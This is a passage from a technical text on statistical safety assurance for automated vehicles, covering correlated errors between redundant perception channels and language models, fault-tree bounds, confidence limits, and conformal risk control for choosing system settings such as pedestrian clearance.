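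They also calculated that proving a low enough correlation takes about as many frames as testing the whole system directly. Their formula relies on a normal approximation, which is doubtful for rare misses, but counting joint misses leads to the same conclusion. Showing with 95% confidence that the joint miss rate is at most q requires about 3/q cases without a joint miss, however many channels the system has.

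This objection concerns how hard the benefit of a second channel is to prove. At a correlation of 0.1, adding a second channel with a 1% miss rate still prevents about nine in ten misses. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), which describes the redundant channels in BMW's Personal Pilot L3, notes a related rule in ISO 26262. Engineers can use redundancy to lower the required integrity level only if each channel meets the initial safety requirement by itself. The rule governs how rigorously they develop each channel, but it also limits how far they can rely on the combination.

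### Shared errors in neural networks

Gottschalk and colleagues also measured correlations between the errors of image classifiers. The correlation was 0.71 for two networks trained on the same handwritten letters. Training them on separate images lowered it to 0.58, while changing the architecture or the starting weights made almost no difference. On small colour photographs, separate training data lowered the correlation from about 0.74 to 0.65.

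Another experiment compared five networks that saw the same image with five that each saw a three-dimensional digit from a different angle. The different angles were a simple stand-in for different sensors.

| | Same image (letters) | Different angles (digits) |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy of one network | 91% | 75% |
| Mean correlation between errors | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| All five wrong, if independent | 0.0006% | 0.1% |
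| All five wrong, measured | 4% | 3% |

Different views reduced the correlation far more than separate training data did, but all five networks still failed together about 30 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. The researchers caution that the results do not transfer directly to cameras, radar and lidar. The networks' error rates are also far higher than those of a usable safety system.

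Training networks to make different errors helped only slightly. A mild penalty for shared errors raised a two-network committee's accuracy by almost one percentage point, from 93.5%. The strongest penalty brought the correlation below 0.3 but cut the networks' average accuracy from 91% to about 72%.

Errors can remain correlated even among inputs of similar difficulty. Gottschalk and colleagues sorted the images into eight groups by how uncertain the networks were. Correlations were lowest in the most uncertain group, at roughly 0.25 for separately trained networks, and close to 1 in the most confident groups. The confident groups probably contain few errors, and some of those could be wrong labels that both networks disagree with. Even so, multiplying miss rates within each situation is safe only if the engineer has checked for dependence there too.

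Language models also share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares the answers of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard with four options per question, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

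Models from the same company agreed more often, but using different suppliers did not guarantee different errors. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even after the researchers accounted for shared developers.

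These percentages measure how often two models agree when both are wrong. If a system compares their answers and stops when they differ, the share of errors it misses also depends on how often both models are wrong. Suppose each model is wrong on 10% of questions, both are wrong on 5%, and they agree in 60% of those shared errors. The system then misses errors on 3% of questions. If the errors were independent and each model chose at random among three wrong answers, it would miss errors on 0.33%.

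Shared errors also make majority votes less accurate. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. The paper attributes the vote's low accuracy to shared errors. Weak models probably lowered it too, but if 15 models made independent errors and each was right only 70% of the time, their majority would be right 95% of the time.

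### Measuring the joint miss rate

The engineer first defines the joint event in terms of the hazard, for example "both channels miss the same pedestrian for the same five frames". Both channels then process the same recorded encounters, and each encounter counts as one case. This measures dependence between channels and between frames together, without having to model either kind of dependence.

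The labels must come from a source that does not share the channels' weaknesses, such as a separate instrument or people who review the whole recording. A fleet can automatically log every object that only one channel detects, but that log omits joint misses. Automatic labelling can also hide joint misses. When Kim and colleagues used one language model to grade others, it overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked shared errors as correct.

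The table gives the number of independent paired encounters needed to claim a joint miss rate with 95% confidence.

| Claimed joint miss rate | Cases if none is a joint miss | Cases if one is a joint miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | about 47,400 |

The engineer should choose the number of cases and the permitted number of joint misses in advance. If the test permits none, even a good system may fail it. With a true joint-miss rate of 0.01%, a system has a 26% chance of failing a 2,995-case test of the 0.1% claim. Permitting one joint miss and collecting 4,740 cases reduces the chance of failing to about 8%.

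A statistical test that finds no dependence cannot replace this bound. If two channels each miss 1% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.1, a test of 1,000 paired encounters would contain only about one joint miss on average, and a third of such tests would contain none. The engineer might then conclude that the channels are independent and claim a joint miss rate of 0.01%, when the true rate is 0.109%.

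If the channels output prediction sets, the engineer can calibrate the joint event directly. The planner must choose actions that are safe for every value in either set, so that harm requires both sets to omit the truth. The nonconformity score for an encounter is

R = min(R₁/w₁, R₂/w₂),

where R₁ and R₂ are the two channels' scores for the true value, and w₁ and w₂ are positive scales chosen on separate data. If the conformal threshold for R is C, the channels use the thresholds Cw₁ and Cw₂. Both sets omit the truth only when R exceeds C, which has probability at most α. The earlier score for a whole trajectory used a maximum because any single miss could cause harm. Here the minimum is correct because harm needs both misses.

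This calibration requires no assumption about how the channels' errors are related. If one channel usually does well where the other does badly, R and the thresholds are small. The calibration needs as many paired cases as it would for a single event with the same α, which is 29,956 for 95% confidence when α is 0.01%.

Calibrating two channels separately to a 1% miss rate takes only 368 cases each for 95% confidence in both. Multiplying their miss rates would also give 0.01%, but this assumes that the channels err independently. That assumption replaces more than 29,000 paired encounters. An engineer who can collect only 3,000, and finds no joint miss among them, can claim a joint miss rate of at most 0.1%, which is a tenth of either channel's guaranteed limit but ten times the product.

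## Carry component failure bounds through a fault tree

Real vehicles combine redundant channels with components whose failure alone can cause harm. They also contain pumps, power supplies and ordinary software, which have no prediction sets. To calculate one probability of harm from all of these, engineers use a fault tree, a diagram that traces an undesired event back to the combinations of failures that would cause it.

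The nuclear industry took up quantitative risk analysis after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981) wrote the industry's standard guide, *Fault Tree Handbook*, for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), an early calculation gave such a low probability of mission success that NASA avoided further quantitative analysis until after the Challenger accident in 1986.

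### Gates and cut sets

The root of the tree is the top event, such as "the car hits the pedestrian in this encounter". The leaves are basic events, the failures that the engineer does not break down any further. Gates connect them. The output of an OR gate occurs if at least one input occurs, and the output of an AND gate occurs only if all of them do. For independent inputs with probabilities p₁ to p_m,

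P(OR) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_m),

P(AND) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_m.

*Fuzzy Fault Trees* (Dang, Peterseim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the calculation with a road trip that fails if both the phone and the car fail. The car fails if the engine or the battery fails. With failure probabilities of 80% for the phone, 10% for the engine and 40% for the battery, the car fails with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.6, or 46%, and the trip with probability 0.8 × 0.46, or 36.8%.

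A minimal cut set is a set of basic events that together cause the top event, with no smaller subset that would also cause it. Basgöze, Volk and colleagues (2022), in *BDDs Strike Back*, note that cut sets with few elements point to weak spots. The road trip has two, {phone, engine} and {phone, battery}. The top event occurs exactly when every event in at least one minimal cut set occurs, so the union bound gives

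P(top event) ≤ Σ P(all events in the cut set occur),

where the sum runs over the minimal cut sets. For the road trip this is 8% + 32% = 40%, slightly above the exact 36.8%. With rare failures, the difference is usually negligible.

Working upward gate by gate gives the wrong answer if a basic event appears in several places. Suppose two redundant channels each miss 1% of pedestrians, independently, and share a power supply that is down in 0.1% of encounters. Treating each channel as "misses or has no power" and multiplying gives 0.012%. The correct figure is 0.11%, because a power failure disables both channels. To get it, the engineer splits the calculation on the shared event:

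P(top) = p × P(top | supply fails) + (1 − p) × P(top | supply works) = 0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.0001.

Basgöze and colleagues' software repeats this split automatically, using a compact diagram of yes-or-no questions called a binary decision diagram.

### A learned module as a basic event

Reliability engineers commonly give a part such as a pump a constant failure rate λ, so that it fails within t hours with probability 1 − e^(−λt) and then stays broken. A detector can fail on one pedestrian and work on the next, so its failures are more naturally measured as a probability per demand.

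All inputs to the fault tree must use the same unit. If the top event is a collision in one encounter, a detector that misses 0.1% of pedestrians enters the tree as 0.001. A brake pump with a failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour enters it as the probability that the pump is not working when the pedestrian appears. If the car checks the pump only at the start of each one-hour trip, that probability averages about 5 × 10⁻⁷.

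The engineer also has to fix the situation. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, built a fault tree for collisions between a self-parking car and pedestrians, and listed the conditions that affect each event. The car's speed affects detection, braking and the collision itself. Rain affects detection directly and braking through the wet road. A tree with a single average probability for each event treats these effects as unrelated. The remedy is to evaluate the tree in each situation s and weight the results by exposure:

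P(top) = Σ P(s) × P(top | s).

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance convert their hazard analysis into a Bayesian network, a graph of conditional probabilities. While the car drives, the network takes in the current weather, light and speed, and outputs an updated estimate of the detector's performance with its variance.

Finally, a basic event either happens or doesn't. Course slides from HPI (2013), a German computing institute, reproduce a NASA warning that partial failures, such as a valve that opens only partway, are hard to model as events. An error in estimated distance is a partial failure, so the engineer has to choose how large the error must be to count as dangerous. For the stopped car, the pattern of 14 or more missed frames should be a single basic event, because an AND gate over single-frame misses would treat them as independent.

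### Why α is not a failure rate

α is a limit that the engineer chose before calibration, so it is not the module's failure probability. It doesn't describe the module the way a pump's failure rate describes the pump. A good detector and a bad one can both have α = 1% and differ only in the size of their prediction sets.

α can serve as an upper bound on one particular basic event, "the prediction set omits the true value". If the tree describes a threshold that the manufacturer has already fixed, the bound should be the calibration-conditional one. The tree then needs another basic event for encounters in which the planner finds no safe action.

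α is also useless for deciding which component to improve. Engineers often rank basic events by Birnbaum importance, which is P(top | event occurs) − P(top | event does not occur). For the road trip, it is 0.46 for the phone, 0.48 for the engine and 0.72 for the battery, so each percentage point off the battery's failure probability lowers the trip's by 0.72 points. To turn this into an expected gain, the engineer has to know how often each component really fails and how much a repair would change that.

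Estimating a component's failure probability requires fresh test cases, counting only the error that appears in the fault tree as a failure. Suppose a detector calibrated at α = 1% makes 12 dangerous misses in 3,000 new encounters. Its measured failure rate is 0.4%, and the exact 95% upper bound is about 0.65%. Both are below α because α limits all misses, many of which are harmless.

### From test results to a bound on the top event

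That exact bound is the Clopper–Pearson limit. For k failures in n independent trials, the upper limit u is the failure probability at which k or fewer failures would occur with probability δ:

P(Binomial(n, u) ≤ k) = δ.

The solution is the (1 − δ) quantile of Beta(k + 1, n − k). *Certified computation of Buehler confidence limits for system reliability* (Li, 2026) gives the equivalent formula for the probability of success. With no failures, the limit simplifies to u = 1 − δ^(1/n), which is close to 3/n at 95% confidence.

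An engineer can insert these upper limits into the tree if the tree is coherent, meaning that a component failure never makes the top event less likely. Trees built only from AND and OR gates are coherent. If every true probability is at most its limit, the top-event probability is at most the value calculated from the limits. The gate formulas still have to be correct, so multiplying limits under an AND gate requires evidence that the failures are independent.

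In a system with a backup, using the upper limit for every component's failure rate can underestimate the system's hazard rate. *Architecture-Guided Test Resource Allocation Via Logic* (Eberhart, Yamada and colleagues, 2021) mentions systems that use module B if module A works and module C otherwise. Suppose a car uses a learned planner when its map module works and a cautious backup when the map fails. The learned planner causes harm in 1% of encounters and the backup in 0.1%. If the map fails in 10% of encounters, the car causes harm in 0.91% of encounters. With an upper limit of 50% for map failures, the calculation gives only 0.55%, because more map failures mean more use of the safer backup. The engineer therefore has to use the lower limit for the map. In a larger tree with independent basic events, it is enough to try every combination of lower and upper limits and keep the worst result,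 because the highest possible hazard rate always occurs at one of these combinations.

The calculated value is a valid bound only if all the limits hold, so the permitted error probabilities δ add up across components, as they do across modules and policy updates.

### Ten components without a failure

Suppose a system fails if any one of its ten components fails, and each component has passed 3,000 independent trials without a failure. The 95% upper confidence limit on one component's failure probability is 1 − 0.05^(1/3000), or 0.0998%. The ten limits sum to about 1.0%, but their error probabilities sum to 50%, so the guaranteed joint confidence is 50%. If the ten test campaigns are independent, the joint confidence is 0.95¹⁰, or 60%. For 95% joint confidence without assuming independence, each limit's error probability δ has to be 0.5%. Each limit then rises to 0.176%, and their sum to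 about 1.8%.

| Method | Bound on system failure | Guaranteed confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ten separate 95% limits | 1.0% | 50% |
| Ten separate 99.5% limits | 1.8% | 95% |
| Buehler limit for independent components | 0.1% | 95% |
| 3,000 clean trials of the whole system | 0.1% | 95% |

The separate limits are so loose because their sum describes a system in which all ten components are as bad as their own tests allow. If every component failed in 0.0998% of trials, the probability of seeing no failures in 30,000 trials would be 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion.

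A Buehler limit considers all the test results together. The engineer first ranks the possible results from best to worst, for example by the total number of failures. The limit is then the highest system failure probability at which a result at least as good as the observed one would still have a probability above δ. For ten independent components in series, the probability of a perfect result is

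(1 − p₁)³⁰⁰⁰ × … × (1 − p₁₀)³⁰⁰⁰ = R³⁰⁰⁰,

where R is the probability that the whole system works. If R were below 0.05^(1/3000), a perfect result would have a probability below 5%. The system's failure probability is therefore at most 0.0998% with 95% confidence, exactly as if the engineer had tested the whole system 3,000 times.

The components don't have to fail independently on the road. If the ten test campaigns were independent, the same argument limits the sum of the ten failure probabilities to 0.0999%. By the union bound, the probability that at least one component fails is no more than that sum, however the failures are related in operation. One failure among the 30,000 trials would raise the Buehler limit to about 0.16%, compared with 1.8% from separate limits.

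If the components have different numbers of clean trials, the smallest number determines the Buehler limit. With 3,000 trials for nine components and 300 for the tenth, the limit is 1.0%, and further testing of the nine would not lower it. For more complicated trees, Eberhart and colleagues built Astrahl, a tool that proposes how to divide the remaining budget based on the tree, the current confidence in each component, and an estimate of how quickly testing raises that confidence.

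Outside simple cases, a Buehler limit requires numerical optimisation, which can overstate reliability if it goes wrong. Li gives an example with two components in series that passed six and eight trials without a failure. At 90% confidence, the correct lower limit on system reliability is 68.1%, while combining separate limits for the components gives only 41.7%. An optimiser that stops too early might report 72.25%. If the components' true reliabilities are 80% and 90%, the system's is 72%, and a perfect test result has an 11.3% probability. The reported limit would then exceed the true reliability more often than the permitted 10%.

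Li's algorithm avoids this by dividing the possible component reliabilities into regions and discarding a region only after proving that it cannot contain the minimum, so the limit is valid whenever the computation stops. Li tested it only on systems with one or two components and calls larger systems the main unsolved difficulty. An engineer with ten components and several failures may therefore have to use the separate limits, which are valid but loose.

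### Bayesian, fuzzy and interval methods

A Bayesian analysis gives each failure probability a prior distribution, updates it with the test results, and simulates the tree many times to obtain a distribution for the top event. This handles mixed evidence well because the prior can include experience with earlier versions of a component. But safety tests often produce no failures, and the prior then strongly influences the answer.

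A uniform prior has the same effect as adding one imaginary failure and one imaginary success to each component's data. For a single component, it gives almost exactly the Clopper–Pearson limit. For the ten components in series in the example, it gives a higher limit than the Buehler method because the imaginary failures add up across components.

| Imaginary failures per component | Bayesian 95% limit for the system |
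|---|---|
| 1 (uniform prior) | 0.52% |
| 0.5 | 0.31% |
| 0.1 | 0.10% |

Using ten uniform priors means assuming, before any test, that the system works on about one in a thousand demands. That is unrealistically pessimistic for a system anyone would build, but a prior chosen to give 0.10% is also hard to defend, so a safety case should report the result for several priors.

Fuzzy fault trees are meant for basic events that lack good data, where an expert can say only that a failure probability is "approximately 0.3". In an earlier paper, *Fuzzy Fault Trees Formalized*, Dang, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga (2024) distinguish this lack of knowledge from natural variation in when components fail. A fuzzy number assigns each possible value a degree of membership between 0 and 1. In the road trip example, phone failure probabilities of 80% (degree 1) and 50% (degree 0.7) give trip failure probabilities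 of 36.8% and 23%, with the same degrees.

The later paper makes this practical for large trees. At each degree of membership, the possible values of a basic event form an interval. Because the tree is coherent, an ordinary fault-tree program needs to run only twice per degree, once with the lower end of every interval and once with the upper end. With ten degrees, the calculation took less than three seconds for each of 125 test trees, which had 239 nodes on average.

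A fuzzy result can show which guesses matter most, but it cannot support a claim of 95% confidence, because a degree of 0.7 is not a 70% probability and nothing links it to how often experts are right. Some analysts convert each fuzzy number to a single value before the calculation, which removes the uncertainty from the result.

Interval methods use only a lower and an upper limit for each probability. Eberhart and colleagues give an example where software works with a probability between 50% and 80% and hardware between 30% and 99%. If the system needs both, it works with a probability between 15% and 79.2%. Their rules are sound only for independent events that each appear once in the tree, so the shared power supply would invalidate them. The result is as reliable as the input intervals, so it has a known confidence level if they are Clopper–Pearson intervals but not if they come from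 expert judgement.

For a learned module with test data, confidence limits are the best default because they need no prior. Bayesian methods are useful when relevant earlier evidence exists, and fuzzy numbers are best kept for exploring a design before testing.

### Estimates for each situation

In CUBICS, Herd and colleagues divide the operating conditions into combinations such as "rainy, night", count the module's successes and failures in each, and use Bayesian updating to estimate its performance under each combination. The data can come from tests or from shadow mode, in which the module runs in a vehicle without controlling it. If the conditions are uncertain, the method splits the evidence between the possible combinations. With an 80% probability of rain, one miss counts as 0.8 misses in rain and 0.2 in dry weather.

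In a simulation with eight situations and known failure rates, the estimates came close to the true values after 5,000 cycles. A second test used an object detector on 10,000 images from BDD100K, a public driving dataset, with each labelled person as one trial.

| Situation | Found | Missed | Estimated share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% |
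| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% |

The overall figure doesn't show the poor result for fog, which is based on only 22 people. When the researchers combined the separate estimates, the expected share stayed at 65.3%, but their measure of uncertainty was about 21 times as high as for the pooled data. The larger value accounts for the situations with little data and for uncertainty about how often each situation occurs.

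For a fault tree, an engineer should use an upper limit on the miss rate, calculated from these counts, instead of the expected value. In fog at dawn or dusk, the expected miss rate is 75%, but the exact 95% upper limit is 91%. The difference is greatest when there is very little data. The test images contained only one truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it. Adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure gives an estimated detection rate of one third, even though the detector found no such trucks in the test.

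Sorting images into the wrong situation can also distort the estimates. Herd and colleagues moved results from clear days into other situations and concluded that such mistakes mainly reduce the benefit of separate estimates. But based on their numbers, the mistakes seem to cause a more serious problem for rare situations. Moving 1% of the clear-day results, about 42 people, into "foggy, dawn or dusk" would raise the estimated share found from 25% to 51%. The uncertainty given by the paper's formula would fall from 0.083 to 0.030, so the estimate would be too high yet appear more certain.

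Herd and colleagues have applied CUBICS to single components and leave combining components to future work. They also acknowledge that CUBICS gives missing a nearby pedestrian the same weight as missing a distant, half-hidden one. The number of situations grows quickly with the number of conditions, and ten conditions with two values each make 1,024 situations. The overall estimate also leaves out situations that nobody listed.

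### Hazards in which every component works

A tree of component failures can omit hazards in which every component meets its specification. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 16 metres ahead of a car travelling at 10 m/s. Braking at 5 m/s² takes 10 metres, which leaves 0.6 seconds to react. The specifications allow the detector 0.3 seconds, the planner 0.2 and the brakes 0.2. If each takes its full time, the car needs 17 metres to stop and hits the pedestrian at about 3 m/s. No basic event has occurred, so the tree gives this collision a probability of zero.

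The emergency stops that large prediction sets cause belong here too, because the car behind can run into the vehicle even when the detector, planner and brakes have all worked as designed.

Fault trees can include more than broken parts. According to the *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, the analysis covers the system in its environment, and faults can include human errors, software errors "or any other pertinent events". The engineer could add the basic event "total delay exceeds 0.6 seconds", or tighten the three specifications until they add up to 0.6 seconds. Both repairs are sound, but someone has to notice the problem first. System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method associated with the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, helps analysts notice it because they start from unsafe control actions, such as braking too late, and look for ways these could arise even if nothing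 has failed.

The objection also means that the Buehler calculation cannot fully replace trials of the whole system. Ten sets of 3,000 clean component trials give the same 0.1% bound as 3,000 clean trials of the whole system, but the component trials bound only the probability that a listed component fails. Failures in trials of the assembled car would also include collisions caused by the 0.7-second delay, provided the trials include pedestrians who step out at 16 metres.

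## Calibrate the loss of the whole system

An engineer can also use trials of the assembled car to choose a setting λ, such as the clearance that the planner keeps from pedestrians or the confidence at which the detector reports an object. The engineer runs the complete pipeline through n calibration encounters at each of several values of λ and selects one at which a statistical bound on the system-level loss meets the target.

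*Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a robot that asks an expert for help when its uncertainty passes a threshold. The researchers judge each threshold by whether whole tasks succeed, because one doubtful movement can affect everything the robot does afterwards. Prinster and colleagues likewise use calibration to choose a policy rather than to describe the errors of a fixed one. Trying several settings on the same encounter usually requires a simulator, because a real encounter happens only once.

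### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended conformal prediction from misses to other losses. Let L_i(λ) be the loss in encounter i at setting λ, where a larger λ means more caution, and let B be the largest possible loss. The method picks the smallest λ for which

(L₁(λ) + L₂(λ) + … + L_n(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The expected loss in a new encounter is then at most α, where α is now the permitted average loss. If the loss is 1 when a prediction set omits the truth and 0 otherwise, the formula gives the usual conformal threshold. SeqCRC, the object-detection method described earlier, extends it to three parameters.

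The guarantee requires exchangeable encounters and a monotone loss, meaning more caution never increases the loss in any encounter. It also requires a most cautious setting whose loss never exceeds α. For collisions, this must be a setting in which none occur, such as staying parked.

To see why the method works, suppose the engineer knew the loss on the new encounter and could pick λ′, the smallest setting at which the average loss over all n + 1 encounters is at most α. Because the encounters are exchangeable, the new one is equally likely to be any of them, so its expected loss at λ′ is at most α. In practice, the engineer doesn't know the new loss and uses the maximum, B, in its place, so the chosen setting is at least as cautious as λ′. If the loss is monotone, the expected loss at the chosen setting is also at most α.

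The invented results below come from 1,000 simulated encounters, each run at six clearances. At the largest clearance, the car brakes so early and so often that other vehicles run into it.

| Clearance | Pedestrian hit | Car struck from behind | All collisions | p-value for all collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 30 | 1 | 31 | over 99.9% |
| 1.0 m | 14 | 1 | 15 | 95.2% |
| 1.5 m | 8 | 1 | 9 | 45.7% |
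| 2.0 m | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2.9% |
| 2.5 m | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.27% |
| 3.0 m | 0 | 6 | 6 | 12.9% |

Suppose the loss counts only pedestrians hit, and a larger clearance never causes the car to hit a pedestrian it would otherwise have missed. At α = 1%, the number of hits plus one must be at most 1% of 1,001, so at most nine hits are allowed. Conformal risk control therefore chooses 1.5 metres, which resulted in eight hits.

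The 1% is an average over possible calibration sets, as with marginal coverage. In one experiment, Angelopoulos and colleagues set a 10% limit on the share of polyp pixels that a medical imaging model misses. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average share missed was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so the measured share must have exceeded 10% in many splits. Some of that variation came from the test images.

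### Learn then Test

A manufacturer that ships one setting needs a guarantee for the calibration set it actually used. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, provide one by treating each setting as a hypothesis to test. It needs independent encounters from one distribution but no monotone loss. The procedure has three steps:

1. For each setting, assume that its true expected loss exceeds α.
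2. Compute a p-value, a bound on the probability of results at least as good as those observed if that assumption is true.
3. Reject the assumption for settings with small enough p-values, correcting for the number of settings tested.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every setting that passes has an expected loss of at most α. The engineer can then choose among these settings by any criterion, such as journey time, even if the choice uses the same data.

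The simplest correction, Bonferroni, divides δ by the number of settings. With δ = 5% and six clearances, a clearance passes only if its p-value is at most 0.83%. When all collisions are counted, only the 2.5-metre clearance passes.

Fixed-sequence testing is often less conservative. The engineer chooses an order in advance, tests each setting at the full 5%, and stops at the first failure. If the order starts at 2.5 metres and goes down, 2.5 and 2.0 metres pass and 1.5 metres fails, so the engineer can use 2.0 metres. Starting at 3.0 metres would have certified nothing, because that setting fails. The engineer can use a separate pilot run to choose the order, but not the calibration results.

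The choice of p-value matters even more at small α. For losses of 0 or 1, the exact value is the binomial probability of seeing k or fewer collisions if the collision rate were α, which is what the table gives. For general losses between 0 and 1, Angelopoulos and colleagues use a formula that combines two inequalities, named after Hoeffding and Bentkus. It gives 0.73% for two collisions and 7.8% for four, so 2.0 metres would no longer pass. *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022) also lists a simpler version,

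p = exp(−2n(α − observed average loss)²),

which applies when the observed average is below α. For two collisions in 1,000 encounters it gives 88%, so it would reject every clearance in the table.

### When more caution causes harm

A system's loss can rise as it becomes more cautious, because it may brake hard, abandon plans or change route. Tabbara and colleagues expected fewer violations as they lowered α, because their simulated car then handed control to its learned backup policy earlier, but the violation rate did not fall steadily. They suggest this happened because they ran only 50 trials per setting and because early handovers put the backup policy in situations unlike those it had trained on. At α = 6%, the car left the road or collided in 22% of trials with the filter that had the largest safety correction, and in 2% with the one that had the smallest. Without any filter, the rate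 was 46%. The large correction also reflects a less accurate filter, so comparing the two filters does not isolate the effect of caution.

Conformal risk control can fail badly with such losses, because a dangerous setting may look safe by chance and the method picks the first setting that looks safe enough. Suppose the last setting is completely safe, every other setting has a 20% collision rate, and results at different settings are independent. With 100 calibration encounters and α = 10%, each bad setting has only a 0.23% chance of passing. With 1,000 bad settings, at least one passes 90% of the time, and the expected loss is 18%. Neighbouring settings of a real car give similar results, which weakens the effect.

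One repair is to replace each loss with the worst loss at that setting or any more cautious one:

L̃_i(λ) = max L_i(λ′) over all λ′ ≥ λ.

The new loss is monotone by construction, so the original guarantee applies. In the example, the six encounters with a rear-end collision at 3.0 metres now also count as losses at every smaller clearance. If these six include the encounter with a rear-end collision at every clearance, and none of them also has a pedestrian collision, the totals become 7 at 2.5 metres, 9 at 2.0 and 14 at 1.5. Conformal risk control then gives a clearance of 2.0 metres, whereas the original totals would have given 1.5.

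*What Must a Model Tell a Planner?* (2026) applies this correction to damaged robots, whose planner may switch routes as its safety margin grows. Each robot is one calibration case, and its loss is the share of missions for which the planner picks a route the robot cannot complete. Falling back instead of choosing a route counts as zero loss, which provides the safe endpoint but also gives a perfect score to a robot that always falls back.

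### The 2026 theory for non-monotone losses

Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, keep the original losses and calculate how much the target can be exceeded. For m settings and independent encounters from one distribution,

expected loss ≤ α + B√(ln(2m)/(2n)) + B/(2√(2n ln(2m))),

provided that the expected loss at the most cautious setting is at most α. To get back to α, the engineer subtracts the two extra terms from the target before calibrating. The most cautious setting must then meet this lower target.

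With 100 settings and B = 1, the extra terms add 5.6 percentage points at 1,000 encounters and 1.8 points at 10,000. Reducing them to 0.01 points takes about 317 million encounters. With exact p-values and a Bonferroni correction, Learn then Test can certify one of 100 settings at α = 0.01% and δ = 5% after 76,006 encounters without a collision. The encounter counts differ so much because the formula does not account for the low variance of rare losses. Aldirawi and colleagues also derive tighter corrections for losses with low variance. They prove that the general rate of √(ln m/n) is unavoidable for this way of choosing λ, but other ways may do better.

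The correction was tested on an object detector with a loss that penalises both missed objects and too many boxes. The target was 33%, and each of 3,000 random splits used 2,500 calibration images.

| Method | Splits above the target | Average boxes per image |
|---|---|---|
| Standard conformal risk control | 48% | 5.1 |
| Worst loss at this or any more cautious setting | 2% | 12.6 |
| Corrected target | 1% | 8.7 |

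The standard method controls the average, which was close to 33%, so the 48% is not a violation. The corrected method worked well in practice, but its proof probably does not cover this test, because the correction for 200 settings lowers the target to about 29% and the measured loss at the last setting was still above that, at about 32%. The researchers acknowledge that they did not establish the endpoint condition.

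*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) takes a different approach based on stability. Let β be the most that the expected loss can increase when the new case is left out of the calibration data. If a method would keep the expected loss at or below α − β with that case included, it keeps the loss at or below α without it. For monotone losses, conformal risk control has β = 0, which recovers the original guarantee.

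In practice, Angelopoulos estimates β by resampling the calibration data. The estimate was 0.6 percentage points for an image classifier that answers only when confident, and 0.007 points for tumour segmentation. No one has yet proved that these estimates are valid. They are also poorly suited to rare accidents. If no calibration run ended in a collision, no resample would contain one either, and the estimated β would be zero however dangerous the missing cases were.

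Both papers give better bounds for losses that change smoothly with λ, but a collision count changes in jumps, because a slightly larger clearance can turn a near miss into a crash with the car behind.

### Using the permitted loss better

Even with a monotone loss, conformal risk control often leaves part of the permitted loss unused. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (Bai and Ramdas, 2026) calculates the unused part for every possible set of n + 1 cases and redistributes it. The resulting rule is never more cautious than the original. In an image-classification test with 50 calibration cases and a 15% target, the average risk rose from 14.21% to 14.95% and the average prediction set shrank from 10.77 to 8.92 labels. A safety engineer may prefer to keep the unused part as a reserve, because the guarantee depends on exchangeability.

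Using the same λ for every input also protects easy cases too much and hard ones too little. *ReCIRC* (Marcondes e Resende, Graziadei and colleagues, 2026) estimates how quickly the loss falls as λ increases for each input, then calibrates a common expected loss instead of a common λ. A car using this method might keep one metre of clearance by day and three in fog. Across eight experiments, the method had the lowest average risk in the worst-affected group. If the estimates are wrong, the guarantee still holds on average over all inputs, but the car may still be less safe in fog than by day.

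Averages can also hide rare disasters when the loss measures the severity of injuries. Yeh, Christianson and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Risk Training*, therefore control conditional value-at-risk, the average loss among the worst cases, for example the worst 5%. They replace each loss L with

t + max(0, L − t)/0.05,

where t is a number chosen on separate data, and calibrate as before. For a simple collision loss, this adds nothing. If collisions happen in fewer than 5% of encounters, the average loss in the worst 5% is just 20 times the collision rate.

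Yeh and colleagues also include risk control in training. They split each training batch in two, use one part to set λ and the other to measure performance, and adjust the model while accounting for how its changes affect λ. In tests on tumour segmentation and battery storage, this gave better average performance than calibrating a finished model to the same risk limit. To train a driving system this way, engineers would need a smoother loss than collisions, such as the closest distance to a pedestrian. They would still have to calibrate the finished system on fresh encounters.

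### One parameter for several modules

A pipeline has several thresholds, and moving them separately can make one module more cautious and another less so. *ConRAD* (Horchidan, Zeiher and colleagues, 2026) ties all the thresholds to one parameter. Its database experiment involves no vehicles or physical harm, but it directly tests how much whole-pipeline calibration gains over the union bound.

The database is a knowledge graph, a collection of facts that link entities, with many links missing. A three-step query might go from drugs to proteins to biological pathways to side effects. At each step, a neural network scores possible missing links, and the system keeps those above a threshold. If it drops a correct link at the first step, later steps cannot recover it. The loss is the share of correct answers missing from the final result, or one minus recall.

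ConRAD sets the threshold of step j to

λ_j = Q_j(η^γ_j),

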